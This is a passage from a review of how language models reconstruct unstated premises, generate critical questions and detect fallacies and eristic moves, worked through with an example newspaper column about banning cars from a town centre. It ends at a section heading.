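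Two papers use logic to check whether a supplied premise completes the inference. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek v3.2 writes one, two or three intermediate premises, and other programs translate everything into logical formulas. For comparison, the model also writes unhelpful premises, which should leave the claim contradicted or undecided. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, look for premises that explain both supports and attacks. For an attack, the premise shows how one statement contradicts another.

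Such a check can reveal that something is still missing, but it would favour the wrong premise for S3, because the uncharitable premise makes S1 follow strictly, while the charitable one only gives a reason in favour of S1.

### Choosing the missing part from a list

Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of many right answers by using multiple-choice questions. They removed one or two components from arguments in seven corpora where people had already marked the argument structure, and asked models to pick the missing ones. The resulting Argument Reasoning Tasks contain 112,212 questions of sixteen types. Each question has one correct option and four wrong ones from the same text. For the column, a model might be given S1 and have to pick which of five sentences supports it.

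GPT-4o had the highest average score of the seven models given the full test. The table gives its F1 scores as percentages for two kinds of structure: chains, in which one component supports the next, and convergent premises. The researchers treat 20 as the score expected from guessing.

| Texts | Components per text | Chains | Convergent premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short argumentative texts | 5 | 50 | 11 |
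| Medical abstracts | 7 | 49 | 34 |
| Student essays | 15 | 50 | 36 |
| *Question Time*, a UK television debate | 15 | 54 | 47 |
| US election debates and Reddit | 17 | 58 | 46 |
| Public comments on debt collection | 26 | 65 | 45 |
| Computer-graphics papers | 324 | 90 | 86 |

Gemechu and colleagues attribute the high scores on the graphics papers to the incorrect answer options. The program draws these at random from the same text, so in a paper with 324 components they tend to be about something else and are easy to rule out. This may also explain much of the rest of the table, since the chain scores rise almost in step with the number of components. If so, the test is a poor measure of which genres are hard. DeepSeek-R1's scores are some evidence against this explanation, because it scored only 57 on chains in the graphics papers, compared with 62 on the public comments.

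The researchers did not test any humans and instead use agreement among the original annotators, a kappa of 0.6, as an upper bound. But those annotators had a different and harder task, and kappa is not on the same scale as F1.

Some of the low scores are also hard to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.16 on chains in the short texts, far below the score expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the form of its answers as well as its reasoning. The researchers' conclusion that language models can't understand argumentative structure is too strong for their results. On one of the hardest tasks, finding two convergent premises, scores rose from 10 for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for GPT-4o and 42 for o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024.

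Writing the missing component was harder than choosing it. GPT-4o's F1 fell to 26 on 95 examples, mostly because it copied or joined sentences already in the text. This task is still easier to score than reconstructing premises a writer left out, because the researchers removed only components that had been stated. Columnists often leave out premises because they find them too obvious or too awkward to state.

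### Questioning a step by its scheme

An analyst can use argumentation schemes to test a step in an argument without settling the exact wording of its missing premise. The analyst identifies the scheme the step follows, looks up that scheme's critical questions and checks the text for answers.

S3 fits two schemes, argument from analogy and argument from cause to effect. On the second reading, car bans tend to raise takings, so a ban would raise them here. The table adapts the usual questions for each scheme to the column.

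| Scheme | Critical question | What the column offers |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Are the towns alike in what matters to shops? | Nothing |
| Analogy | Did takings really rise, and by how much? | An assertion without figures |
| Analogy | Did a ban hurt trade in any similar town? | Nothing |
| Cause | Were takings already rising before the ban? | Nothing |
| Cause | Could something else explain the rise, such as a new railway station? | Nothing |
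| Cause | Could anything here prevent the same effect? | S4: shops could not receive deliveries |

Nothing in the column settles any of these questions in the columnist's favour. S4, the only sentence that bears directly on the last question, counts against the closure.

A program that classifies S3 only as an argument from analogy may miss the question about the railway station. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a judge model has to classify the reasons that other models give in moral dilemmas. It picks one of thirteen schemes, then rewords that scheme's questions to fit the case without adding facts. The thirteen include analogy but not cause to effect. If none of them fits, the judge chooses from about 45 others, which may not come with ready-made questions.

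*TRACE* (2026) proposes scoring an argument based on the share of applicable critical questions that the writer answers. S3 would get zero out of six. The score is easy to compute once the answers are known, but it gives trivial and decisive questions the same weight. It also favours long texts, since a seven-sentence column has no room to answer six questions about one sentence.

### The shared task on critical questions

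Producing good questions is a separate skill. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) introduced the task and reported that many of the questions models wrote weren't critical. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which thirteen teams submitted systems that wrote three questions about each text.

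The data come from Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. They collected 220 contributions to US election debates, a BBC radio programme on moral issues, and online discussions of subjects such as airline policy. The texts average about 740 characters, roughly twice the length of the column. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled some 5,000 questions about them:

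- A question is *useful* if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. For S3, "Did takings also rise in towns without a ban?" would qualify.
- It is *unhelpful* if it is valid but unlikely to challenge anything, such as "Where exactly does the old town end?"
- It is *invalid* if it is unrelated, too general, badly reasoned or uncritical, or if it introduces something new, such as "Did cycling groups pay the council?"

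Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54. In the competition, a program matched each new question to the most similar labelled one and gave it the same label. The organisers manually judged the unmatched questions in each team's best entry.

The test set had only 34 texts, or 102 questions per system. The winning system had 69 useful questions (67.6%), the runner-up 64 (62.7%) and the better of two simple baselines 54 (52.9%). A lead of five questions is too small to show which of the top two systems is better.

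*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the winning design, in which one model proposes questions and another selects the best. The paper's summary mentions small open models, but according to the organisers the winning run used GPT-4o for both roles. That run generated eight candidate questions per text, half of them based on argumentation schemes. Three of the top four teams found that schemes helped, although scheme-based questions also tended to be more alike.

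Calvo Figueras and colleagues examined the texts on which systems did worst. In one, Hillary Clinton discusses a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, the debate moderator Lester Holt accuses Donald Trump of having lied for years. Many systems put critical questions to Trump instead of questioning Holt's accusation. About half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim.

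The automatic scores were also unreliable. The winner scored only 50.0% before the organisers judged its unmatched questions, so automatic scoring had missed many useful ones. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions without reference questions, none reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels. Models helped when they only had to select the best of several candidates, and every team that added a selection or ranking step reported an improvement.

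*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) reuses the competition's winning design in an essay tutor. One generator writes questions about weak components and quotes the relevant passage, three others write questions about the essay as a whole, and a judge model chooses one question to start a dialogue with the student. This is a sensible use of the method because a poor question does a student little harm. Grading the essay would also require deciding whether the text answers the question, which the competition did not test.

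### Moral arguments from an encyclopedia

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill on three articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Qwen3.7-Max extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote each as explicit premises and a conclusion. Expert reviewers kept about two-thirds of them. They removed arguments that paraphrased the article unfaithfully, whose premises didn't justify the conclusion, or whose conclusion was trivial given the premises.

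Twelve models then had to recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion, usually with the source passage provided. Another model matched their answers to the reference, and its judgements agreed with a human rater's at a kappa of 0.52. F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. Every model did better at finding premises than at finding conclusions.

Much of the shortfall came from the format. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one, which lowered precision. For example, one reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are both wrong. Models tended to split this into two conclusions, and the judge could score both as misses. In follow-up tests, telling models how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the same improved instructions, the mean score of five newer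 models rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

Removing the source passage barely hurt the models' ability to find conclusions, and often helped. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already know these famous arguments. Another possible reason is that some conclusions are so close to their premises that a model could find them by rephrasing. In the published example from deontology, the premises are that people have a right not to be used merely as a means, and that this right rules out using their bodies, labour or talents. The conclusion is that one must never use people in those ways.

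The scores therefore understate how well models can restate a known argument, but high scores would not show that models can find the gap in an unfamiliar one. There is also no human score for comparison.

### Repairing a bad argument, or spoiling a good one

A model that is allowed to add premises can make an argument look better or worse than it is. It could add to S5 the premise that shops can receive deliveries only if motorists rule every street. The columnist's reply would then follow from what the shopkeepers said, and a straw man would look like a fair inference. Or it could add the uncharitable premise to S3 and turn a modest argument into a foolish one. Pastor and Oostdijk warn that anyone who reconstructs an argument risks attacking a straw man.

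Instructions to be charitable can make the first error more likely. *ReviewScore* (2025) introduced a program that rewrites criticisms in peer reviews as deductively valid arguments. A model then checks each rewritten argument and is told to "prefer the strongest sensible reading" of ambiguous passages. When Ryu and colleagues applied this program to everyday arguments, it wrongly recast 81% of the inductive arguments as deductive and failed to reconstruct 82% of the informal fallacies faithfully.

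Their replacement adds three checks: whether each premise matches what the writer meant (*accuracy*), whether anything essential is missing (*completeness*), and whether any premise is unnecessary (*parsimony*). A version that fails a check goes back for revision. The accuracy check should catch errors such as the one in the uncharitable reading of S3, which turns a claim about one medicine into a claim about all medicines. A logic program also tests validity and deletes premises that the proof doesn't use.

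All of the new program's reconstructions passed the validity test, compared with 81% of those that GPT-5.2 produced from a prompt alone at its highest reasoning setting. But the program can make an argument valid by adding a premise, so faithfulness matters more than validity. The two were about level on faithfulness, although the program ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Excluding ties, a model judge preferred GPT-5.2's version in 49% of comparisons. A human expert agreed with the judge on 89% of 120 sampled comparisons.

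The program also looks for fallacies before it reconstructs the argument, because a fallacious argument needs different treatment. This order keeps the program from repairing a bad argument, but it must then assess the reasoning before it has written out the premises. If it wrongly labels S3 a hasty generalisation, it may supply the sweeping premise that makes the label true. It can revise the label only after the later checks have rejected several attempts.

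## Finding fallacies in passages, articles and debates

A program that looks for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument depends on getting that first judgement right. Researchers often report the judgement as one score for "fallacy detection", but it involves four different tasks. The end of the column illustrates them:

- **Is there a fallacy?** Yes. The columnist concludes that the closure should go ahead (S7) because no one has given a reason against it (S6).
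- **Which kind?** An appeal to ignorance, which treats a claim as established because nobody has disproved it. Some lists count this as evading the burden of proof.
- **Where exactly?** In S6 and S7 together. S6 alone only reports on the discussion, and S7 alone only repeats the main claim.
- **Why is it one?** A lack of objections is a good reason only if the people likely to object had a chance to speak and said nothing. The shopkeepers did speak, in S4.

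### Naming a fallacy is easier than noticing one

In 2026, Touché, a series of competitions on argument analysis, scored detecting fallacious arguments and naming the type of fallacy as separate tasks. Each test item is one argument from a Reddit comment, reworded to make sense without the rest of the thread (Touché, *Fallacy Detection 2026*, 2026). There are eight types of fallacy, such as slippery slope, hasty generalisation and appeals to authority, nature or tradition. In the official results (Touché, 2026), one team had a macro-F1 of 0.75 for deciding whether an argument was fallacious and 0.86 for naming the type of those that were, even though random guessing would be right half the time on the first task and only about one time in eight on the second. The best detection score from any team was 0.81.

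Political debates show the same pattern, with lower scores. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used US presidential debates. The best text-only F1 was 0.34 for detecting fallacies and 0.49 for classifying them into six types. The input for detection was a single sentence, according to the competition's website (MM-ArgFallacy2025, 2025). Only two teams entered the detection task, and the competitors mostly used small trained models such as RoBERTa, so 0.34 is weak evidence of what a large current model could do.

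Models find it much easier to name the fallacies in textbook examples. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, tested models on LOGIC, a dataset of examples from teaching websites. When they kept only the fallacy types that also occur in a Reddit dataset, OpenAI's o4-mini named the right type in up to 91% of cases.

Touché's data suggest that this is because writers who set out to illustrate a fallacy tend to make it obvious, which people in real arguments seldom do. The organisers also supplied a second version of each argument, which they had rewritten knowing the correct label. In their sample entry, a Reddit user complains that two Hondas broke down and that "Every Honda I've ever been around has been a headache." In the rewritten version, the user says that every Honda ever made is the same and that two cars are all the proof anyone needs. On the rewritten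 texts, the best scores rose to 0.96 for detecting fallacies and 0.99 for identifying their type. Even a simple program that only weighs how often words occur reached 0.88 and 0.95.

Locating the fallacy is even harder. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), a study of Italian social media posts, the best F1 fell from 0.77 for whole posts to 0.55 for marking the right stretch of text with a coarse label, and to 0.37 for marking it with a fine label under strict scoring. A Llama model not trained on the data scored 0.63 on whole posts. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) also treats posts and stretches of text as separate tasks, with 20 fallacy types that may overlap. *ArgBench* (2026) gives credit on debate transcripts only for exact matches.

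The last task, explaining the fault, often means finding an unstated premise. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an argument that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals. Even if the scandals are real, the argument wrongly assumes that a friend's conduct reflects the candidate's competence. A label such as "ad hominem" does not identify that assumption.

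### When most sentences are sound

Detection is hardest where fallacies are rare. Suppose an article has 100 sentences, five of them fallacious, and a detector finds 80% of the fallacies but wrongly flags 10% of the other sentences. On average, it makes 0.80 × 5 = 4 correct flags and 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 false ones, so about 70% of its flags are false.

The same detector looks much better on a test set in which half the sentences are fallacious. Out of 100 sentences, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 5, so 89% of its flags are right. Its F1 is 0.84 on this test set, compared with 0.43 on the article.

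About half of Touché's test items are fallacious, so its scores also need this adjustment. The table applies the recall and false-alarm rates of Touché's best detectors to the 100-sentence article.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Touché's best, original wording | 78% | 17% | 3.9 | 16.1 | 20% |
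| Touché's best, rewritten with the labels known | 97% | 5% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 50% |

The middle row is probably too pessimistic for a news article, because Touché's organisers chose sound arguments that resemble fallacies, whereas many sentences in an article just report facts. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained a small classifier that wrongly flagged only 5.7% of ordinary Reddit comments. Even at that rate, a detector with 80% recall would raise 5.4 false flags for every 4 correct ones. For four out of five flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would need to be about 1%.

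### The datasets and their labels

The LOGIC dataset, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2022, contains 2,449 short statements and dialogues in 13 fallacy classes. Each example's label presumably reflects the fallacy its writer meant to illustrate. The classes are broader than their names suggest. "Hasty Generalization" includes slippery slopes, and "Intentional Fallacy" includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and "no true Scotsman". A companion dataset, LOGIC-Climate, applies the 13 classes to 1,074 items about climate change.

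In 2022 and 2023, a team led by Pierpaolo Goffredo published work on fallacies in televised US presidential debates. Papadopulos and colleagues used a version of the team's dataset that covers debates from 1960 to 2016 and has about 1,500 labelled items in six classes: ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, false cause, slippery slope and slogan. Appeals to emotion make up 62.5% of the test set, so a program that gave every item that label would be right 62.5% of the time.

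Neither LOGIC nor the 2022 debate set has a class for sound arguments, so testing a model on them cannot show whether it mistakes sound arguments for fallacies. MAFALDA, published in 2024, has such a class and accepts several labels for a passage when more than one is defensible. Singh and colleagues extracted 63 texts without a fallacy from it, but about half were not arguments at all, which makes them easy to label correctly.

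How well human annotators agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. Singh and colleagues had two annotators sort 183 supposedly fallacy-free items from four datasets into three groups: sound arguments that use the same pattern as a fallacy, other arguments, and texts that aren't arguments. Overall agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.74. But when one annotator put an item in the first group, the other agreed only about half the time. The two usually agreed on whether a text was an argument, but had more trouble agreeing on whether an argument used the same pattern as a fallacy, which is the distinction that matters most to a fallacy detector.

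Several of the disagreements between annotators and models have identifiable causes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForEx*, compared 15 model set-ups with the human labels in LOGIC-Climate and found cases of at least two kinds:

- **Missing context.** One item merely says that a man called Barrie now works for a climate institute in Canberra. The human label is "Intentional Fallacy", but 14 of the 15 set-ups found no fallacy. The annotators may have seen the surrounding article, where the sentence could have served as a credential or an insinuation.
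- **Overlapping types.** Another item argues that there are no carbon emissions because carbon is a solid. The human label is "Fallacy of Logic", while 12 set-ups chose equivocation (using one word in two senses) and 11 chose false causality. Some set-ups gave both labels. The argument does slide between two meanings of "carbon", and its conclusion doesn't follow, so equivocation and a failure of logic are both fair descriptions.

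The column has examples of both. An annotator who sees S5 without S4 can't tell that S5 distorts an objection. S3 could be a false cause, a weak analogy or a hasty generalisation, depending on which unstated premise the annotator supplies.

Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which hides the differences. The study of Italian posts keeps both annotators' labels and scores models against each set. Its best model for whole posts scored 0.75 against one annotator's labels and 0.79 against the other's. This gap of 0.04 is larger than many of the improvements that papers on fallacies report.

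### Definitions, counterarguments and patterns

The simplest method is to give a model a list of fallacy names and ask which one fits. The prompt can also include a definition of each fallacy or its standard logical form. Papadopulos and colleagues added a method of their own, which extracts patterns from labelled examples:

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads each training example in LOGIC with its label and explains why the example commits that fallacy.
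2. For each class, o4-mini reads the examples and explanations and writes general patterns. It replaces the subject matter with placeholders but keeps telling words such as "because".
3. The researchers keep the patterns that work best on a separate set of examples, usually three to six per class.
4. A model reads a new text and picks the closest pattern, and the pattern's class supplies the label.

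Step 4 can be applied by hand to S6 and S7. They fit one pattern in the "Intentional Fallacy" class, "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven", if P is "the council should close the old town to cars". The method therefore flags the passage correctly, but readers learn almost nothing from the class name. The pattern itself would be a better explanation.

But the match does not depend on S4. Suppose no shopkeeper had complained, and the council had written to every household and business and received no objection. "No one has given a reason against the closure" would then be true and a decent reason to go ahead, but it would fit the pattern just as well.

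The table shows the percentage of test items that each of six models assigned to the right LOGIC class. The items are short statements or brief dialogues, not full articles.

| What the prompt contains | o4-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 62 | 63 | 63 | 58 | 56 | 61 |
| Definitions | 62 | 65 | 62 | 58 | 59 | 64 |
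| Standard logical forms | 63 | 65 | 63 | 58 | 60 | 63 |
| Extracted patterns | 72 | 73 | 71 | 64 | 65 | 69 |
| Extracted patterns, with a matching step | 70 | 74 | 72 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| Patterns plus similar examples with explanations | 74 | 73 | 73 | 67 | 67 | 71 |

Definitions help little, perhaps because the models already know them. The patterns help every model, but it's less clear that their logical content is the reason. When the researchers replaced the patterns with the most similar training example from each class, o4-mini reached 70% and GPT-4o 71%. Choosing examples by sentence structure instead of meaning did no better. Much of the gain may therefore come from seeing how examples are labelled in this dataset.

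Results on other datasets fit that explanation. On the presidential debates, o4-mini scored 67% with names only, 66% with the LOGIC patterns and 82% with similar examples from the debates themselves. On Reddit comments, the patterns raised its score from 83% to 85%, a difference of about two comments in a test set of 105.

Another method prompts the model with counterarguments. A 2025 version by Jiwon Jeong and two co-authors also uses explanations and the arguer's goals, and ranks the answers by confidence. Papadopulos and colleagues report that it reached 49% accuracy on LOGIC. All six of their own models did better with names only, so the low figure is probably due more to the model or the set-up than to counterarguments. The method suits S6 well because writing a counterargument with the whole column in view encourages the model to go back to S4, which pattern matching does not.

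### Which fallacies have a form to match

Papadopulos and colleagues divide the LOGIC classes into two groups. Eight have patterns with a fairly clear logical form: ad hominem, appeal to popularity, circular reasoning, irrelevant authority, false cause, hasty generalisation, black-and-white thinking and errors of deduction. The other five depend more on meaning and context: red herring, equivocation, emotional language, "Intentional Fallacy" and "Extension Fallacy" (LOGIC's name for attacking an exaggerated version of a proposal). Average accuracy was 22% lower on the second group. Models did best on circular reasoning, while GPT-4.1-mini found no cases of equivocation. Within "Intentional Fallacy", only the burden-of-proof patterns worked.

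A fallacy with a clear form is easier to name, but an argument can have that form without being bad. S3 has the form of a false cause, but whether it is fallacious depends on events in the next town that the column doesn't report.

The context needed to identify a fallacy may therefore be elsewhere in the article or outside it. *Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) classifies red herrings, vagueness and evading the burden of proof as detectable from the article alone, and cherry picking, false analogy, hasty generalisation and false cause as also requiring outside information. A detector given one sentence at a time has neither kind of context. With the whole column, it could check S6 against S4, but it would also need trade figures and local news to judge S3.

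A model's second or later choice is sometimes right when its first is wrong. When Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini to rank the five best-fitting fallacy patterns, the right one came first in 67% of cases, in the top two in 75% and in the top five in 89%. In one example, a doctor defends a drug because it has been standard practice in the department for years and the results have been satisfactory. The model ranked appeal to popularity first and the reference label, irrelevant authority, second. A reader might reasonably object to both labels, since years of satisfactory results are some evidence, though weaker than a trial would provide.

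### What a proof checker can verify

Formal logic seems to offer a stricter test. In the ForEx system, a model names up to three fallacies in a text and explains each choice. The system translates each explanation into Lean 4, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. If the code fails to compile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has up to four attempts to repair it and is instructed not to add new logical content. On average, 37% of the translations compiled without repair, 91% after one repair and 99% after four.

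A pass shows only that the conclusion follows from the model's own translation of the text. In the paper's example, the text says that very strange things are happening on Earth. The translation includes a rule that a claim is a faulty generalisation if it is sweeping, unspecific and based on vague evidence, and it assumes that this claim meets all three conditions. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows, but this is trivial because the model supplied both the rule and the conditions.

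The explanation of S6 could go through in the same way:

- *Rule:* if a claim rests only on the absence of objections, it is an appeal to ignorance.
- *Assumption:* the claim that the closure should go ahead rests only on the absence of objections.
- *Conclusion:* that claim is an appeal to ignorance.

Lean would accept this proof even though the assumption is false. The columnist also cites S2 and S3 to support the closure. S4 has no effect on Lean's check unless the translation includes it.

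Huang and colleagues found this gap when they tested 107 items from LOGIC-Climate. In nearly every set-up, over 90% of the predicted labels came with an explanation that passed Lean's check, but only about 20% of the labels matched the human ones. The match rate was 22% to 23% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 18% for GPT-5.

The match rate somewhat exaggerates the models' failure. They could predict up to three labels per item, but most items had one human label, so many predictions were bound to miss. Of GPT-4o's 236 predictions, 54 matched. The items had at least 137 human labels, so GPT-4o found at most about 40% of them. That is still poor, though some of the human labels, such as the one about Barrie, are hard to justify from the item alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that many mismatches are plausible alternative readings, but a proof that passes isn't evidence of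 this, because a model could produce an equally valid proof for an implausible label.

An earlier system, NL2FOL, translates the argument itself, rather than the model's explanation, into logic. This comes closer to testing the argument, but a validity check would pass the step from S6 to S7 once the translation added the unstated premise, even though S6 is false.

### Flagging whole articles

Readers usually meet fallacies in full articles. Skeptik, a browser extension by Fan and colleagues, works on news sites. It sends an article's text to a language model with definitions and examples of nine fallacies. The model returns the numbers of the suspect sentences and a reason for each. Skeptik underlines those sentences and offers an explanation, counter-evidence and a chat with the model. Its flags use cautious wording, such as "This may be an example of...".

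Fan and colleagues found no dataset of articles that marks which sentences contain which fallacies, so they could not score the detector's flags directly. Instead, they ran the detector on 3,825 articles that the company Ad Fontes Media had rated for reliability and bias. Articles with more flags per 1,000 words tended to be rated less reliable (correlation −0.30) and more biased (0.27). These correlations are weak, and a regression that used the number, density and types of flags explained less than a quarter of the variation in either rating.

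The correlation would also exist if many of the flags were wrong. Opinion pieces contain more arguments than news reports and may use more heated language, and either could lead to flags where there is no fallacy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the flagged fallacies are present.

Their user studies don't fill this gap. Fifty crowd workers read case studies and rated only how useful the detection features seemed, giving them an average of 4.1 out of 5. Five experts tried the tool for about half an hour each. One said it caught things they would probably have missed. Another, a specialist in Chinese propaganda, pointed out that experts in misinformation aren't experts on every topic in the news.

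One of the case studies shows why someone needs to check Skeptik's flags. In an *Economist* explainer on the Iowa caucuses, Skeptik flagged a sentence about low attendance, which begins "Extreme cold during Iowa's fearsome winters can worsen the problem", as part of a hasty generalisation. This looks like a false alarm, though Fan and colleagues present it as a successful detection. Bad weather is an ordinary reason for people to stay at home, and the word "can" makes the claim modest.

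### Are fallacy labels any use?

Some false alarms come from the labels themselves. "Appeal to authority" is the name of a fallacy, but people often rely on authorities, usually with good reason. If the columnist had cited an air-quality scientist on the causes of the town's pollution, that would have been an appeal to authority and a better argument than S2 alone. Slippery slope arguments can also be reasonable, since some first steps do make later ones more likely. On this view, fallacy labels encourage readers to dismiss an argument for its pattern before considering its merits.

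Defenders of fallacy labels reply that a fallacy is a bad use of an argument pattern, and that critical questions separate bad uses from good ones. For example, an appeal to the air-quality scientist passes the critical questions for expert opinion, but an appeal to a television personality who recommends a diet pill does not.

People can apply this test fairly well. Singh and colleagues showed three annotators 72 arguments that were meant to be sound, along with the pattern and critical question for each. The annotators confirmed 67 as valid. Eight real fallacies were planted among the items; two annotators caught seven and the third caught six. The questions don't cover everything, though. Only five of the study's eight fallacy types correspond neatly to one of Walton's schemes. The other three, false dilemma, appeal to nature and "there are worse problems", fit less well.

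The same study tested whether detectors can tell fallacious arguments from sound ones with the same pattern. For each of several hundred fallacious news comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a sound counterpart on the same topic. If the original cited a talk-show host on climate change, the new one might cite a climatologist. The table shows the share of sound arguments that each detector wrongly flagged when it had to name a fallacy type or answer "none". All the items were short comments.

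| Detector | The dataset's own fallacy-free comments | Sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the dataset | 17% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 67% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 33% |

The trained classifier learned to recognise the pattern more than the fault. Gemini also wrote a second argument for each comment, meant to be valid, on the same topic but with a different pattern. The classifier labelled 86% of these as the fallacy that shares their new pattern, and only 0.4% as the original fallacy. Annotators confirmed only 78% of a sample of these arguments as valid, so some of the flags were correct, but too few to explain such a lopsided result.

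Limited evidence from human-written arguments supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues searched existing datasets for sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern and found only 13, seven of which the classifier flagged as fallacious. They warn that the rates for machine-written arguments don't predict how often a detector would err in everyday use.

The models' results also depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, without listing types, all three models flagged the sound arguments that follow a fallacy's pattern less often than the dataset's own fallacy-free comments, by 33 percentage points in Haiku's case. Asking for a type seems to make a model rely more on the pattern, so a tool should probably ask whether an argument is fallacious before asking which fallacy it contains. The models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which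 might have helped them work through the critical questions.

The labels are therefore more useful for finding the right question to ask about an argument than for judging it. A reader who sees only "appeal to authority" may reject a good argument, so it helps to add a question they can check, such as whether the person cited is an expert on air pollution.

Training can also reduce the false alarms. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh added 703 pairs of closely matched sound and fallacious arguments to a classifier's training data. On 300 items from Reddit, the classifier's false-alarm rate fell from 64% to 27%. Its F1 on the standard test set rose by only 0.4 points, so a researcher looking only at that score would have missed the improvement.

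## Recognising eristic moves in an exchange

The columnist avoids answering the shopkeepers' objection by misreporting it (S5) and then denying that anyone objected (S6). Arguing this way is called *eristic*, from the Greek *eris*, a quarrel. An eristic arguer wants to win the exchange, whether or not their side is right.

### Arguing to win

*Dialectic And Eristic* (2014), a paper on the history of the idea, traces the word to Plato. In his *Euthydemus*, two brothers, once expert wrestlers, refute any statement "as readily if it be true as if it be false". They practise on a boy called Clinias, who may answer only yes or no, and they refuse to let Socrates ask questions of his own. Much of their advantage comes from these rules, which a reader would miss by examining their arguments one at a time.

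Both eristics and Socrates refute people, but Plato's *Theaetetus* distinguishes disputers from dialecticians by how they do it. A disputer trips up his opponent as often as he likes, while a dialectician, who is looking for the truth, corrects the other person only when necessary and explains the mistake. Aristotle compared eristic to cheating in an athletic contest. He also thought that eristics and sophists use the same arguments for different reasons, eristics to win and sophists to gain a reputation that earns them money. If he was right, a reader can't tell from the words of an argument whether an eristic or a sophist is making it.

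Around 1830, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer compiled 38 stratagems for holding one's ground in a dispute, whether one is right or wrong. Lemanski (2022), in *Logic Diagrams as Argument Maps in Eristic Dialectics*, argues that Schopenhauer wanted readers to recognise the tricks and defend themselves, although editors have marketed the unfinished manuscript as a guide to always being right. Schopenhauer thought almost everyone argued eristically, because people who disagree each assume that the other has made the mistake.

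Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), treat eristic dialogue as a separate type of conversation that serves as a substitute for fighting, in which the participants try to win, often in the eyes of onlookers. On this account, two students in a debating contest who argue only to win do nothing wrong, since both know it is a contest. *Dialectic And Eristic* objects that this doesn't fit the brothers in Plato's *Euthydemus*, who were playing at a boy's expense. The paper also warns against equating eristic with fallacies, because someone can argue eristically without using them.

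Whether a move is eristic therefore depends on its effect on the exchange, and the same sentence can be fair in one place and eristic in another. If S4 had read, "Our shopkeepers object that drivers should be free to use any street they like," then S5, which says the shopkeepers want motorists to rule every street, would be a blunt but fair summary.

### What a detector has to remember

To recognise an eristic move, a program has to compare it with something outside the sentence, and what that is depends on the move.

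| Move | What to compare it with | When a similar move is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | What the opponent said | The summary is accurate |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Who claimed what, and who has given reasons | The other side made the claim and hasn't defended it |
| Evasion | The question | The speaker openly declines to answer, or explains what is wrong with the question |
| Moving the goalposts | The standard the speaker set earlier | The speaker admits the change and gives a reason for it |
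| Ad hominem | What the point at issue depends on | The argument relies on the person's word or judgement |

S5 is a straw man because it doesn't match S4. But S4 is the columnist's report of what the shopkeepers said, so it could be a distortion too. A program that reads only the column can't check S4 against the shopkeepers' own words, which a debate transcript would contain.

S6 and S7 shift the burden of proof. The columnist proposed the closure and so has to defend it, including against the point about deliveries. S6 makes it look as if the opponents had the burden and failed to meet it. To detect this, a program has to identify the columnist as the source of the proposal and the objection in S4 as unanswered.

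The column has no example of the other three moves, so these are invented. If a shopkeeper asked how the butcher would get his meat and the columnist replied that children deserve clean air, the reply would be a decent reason for the closure but would not answer the question. "One town proves nothing" is a fair reply to S3, but it moves the goalposts if the person saying it had promised to support the ban if a single town could show better trade. Pointing out that the shopkeepers' spokesman has invented delivery figures before is relevant if the case rests on his figures, but not if anyone can see that the street is too narrow for a van to turn.

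### Straw men and the burden of proof

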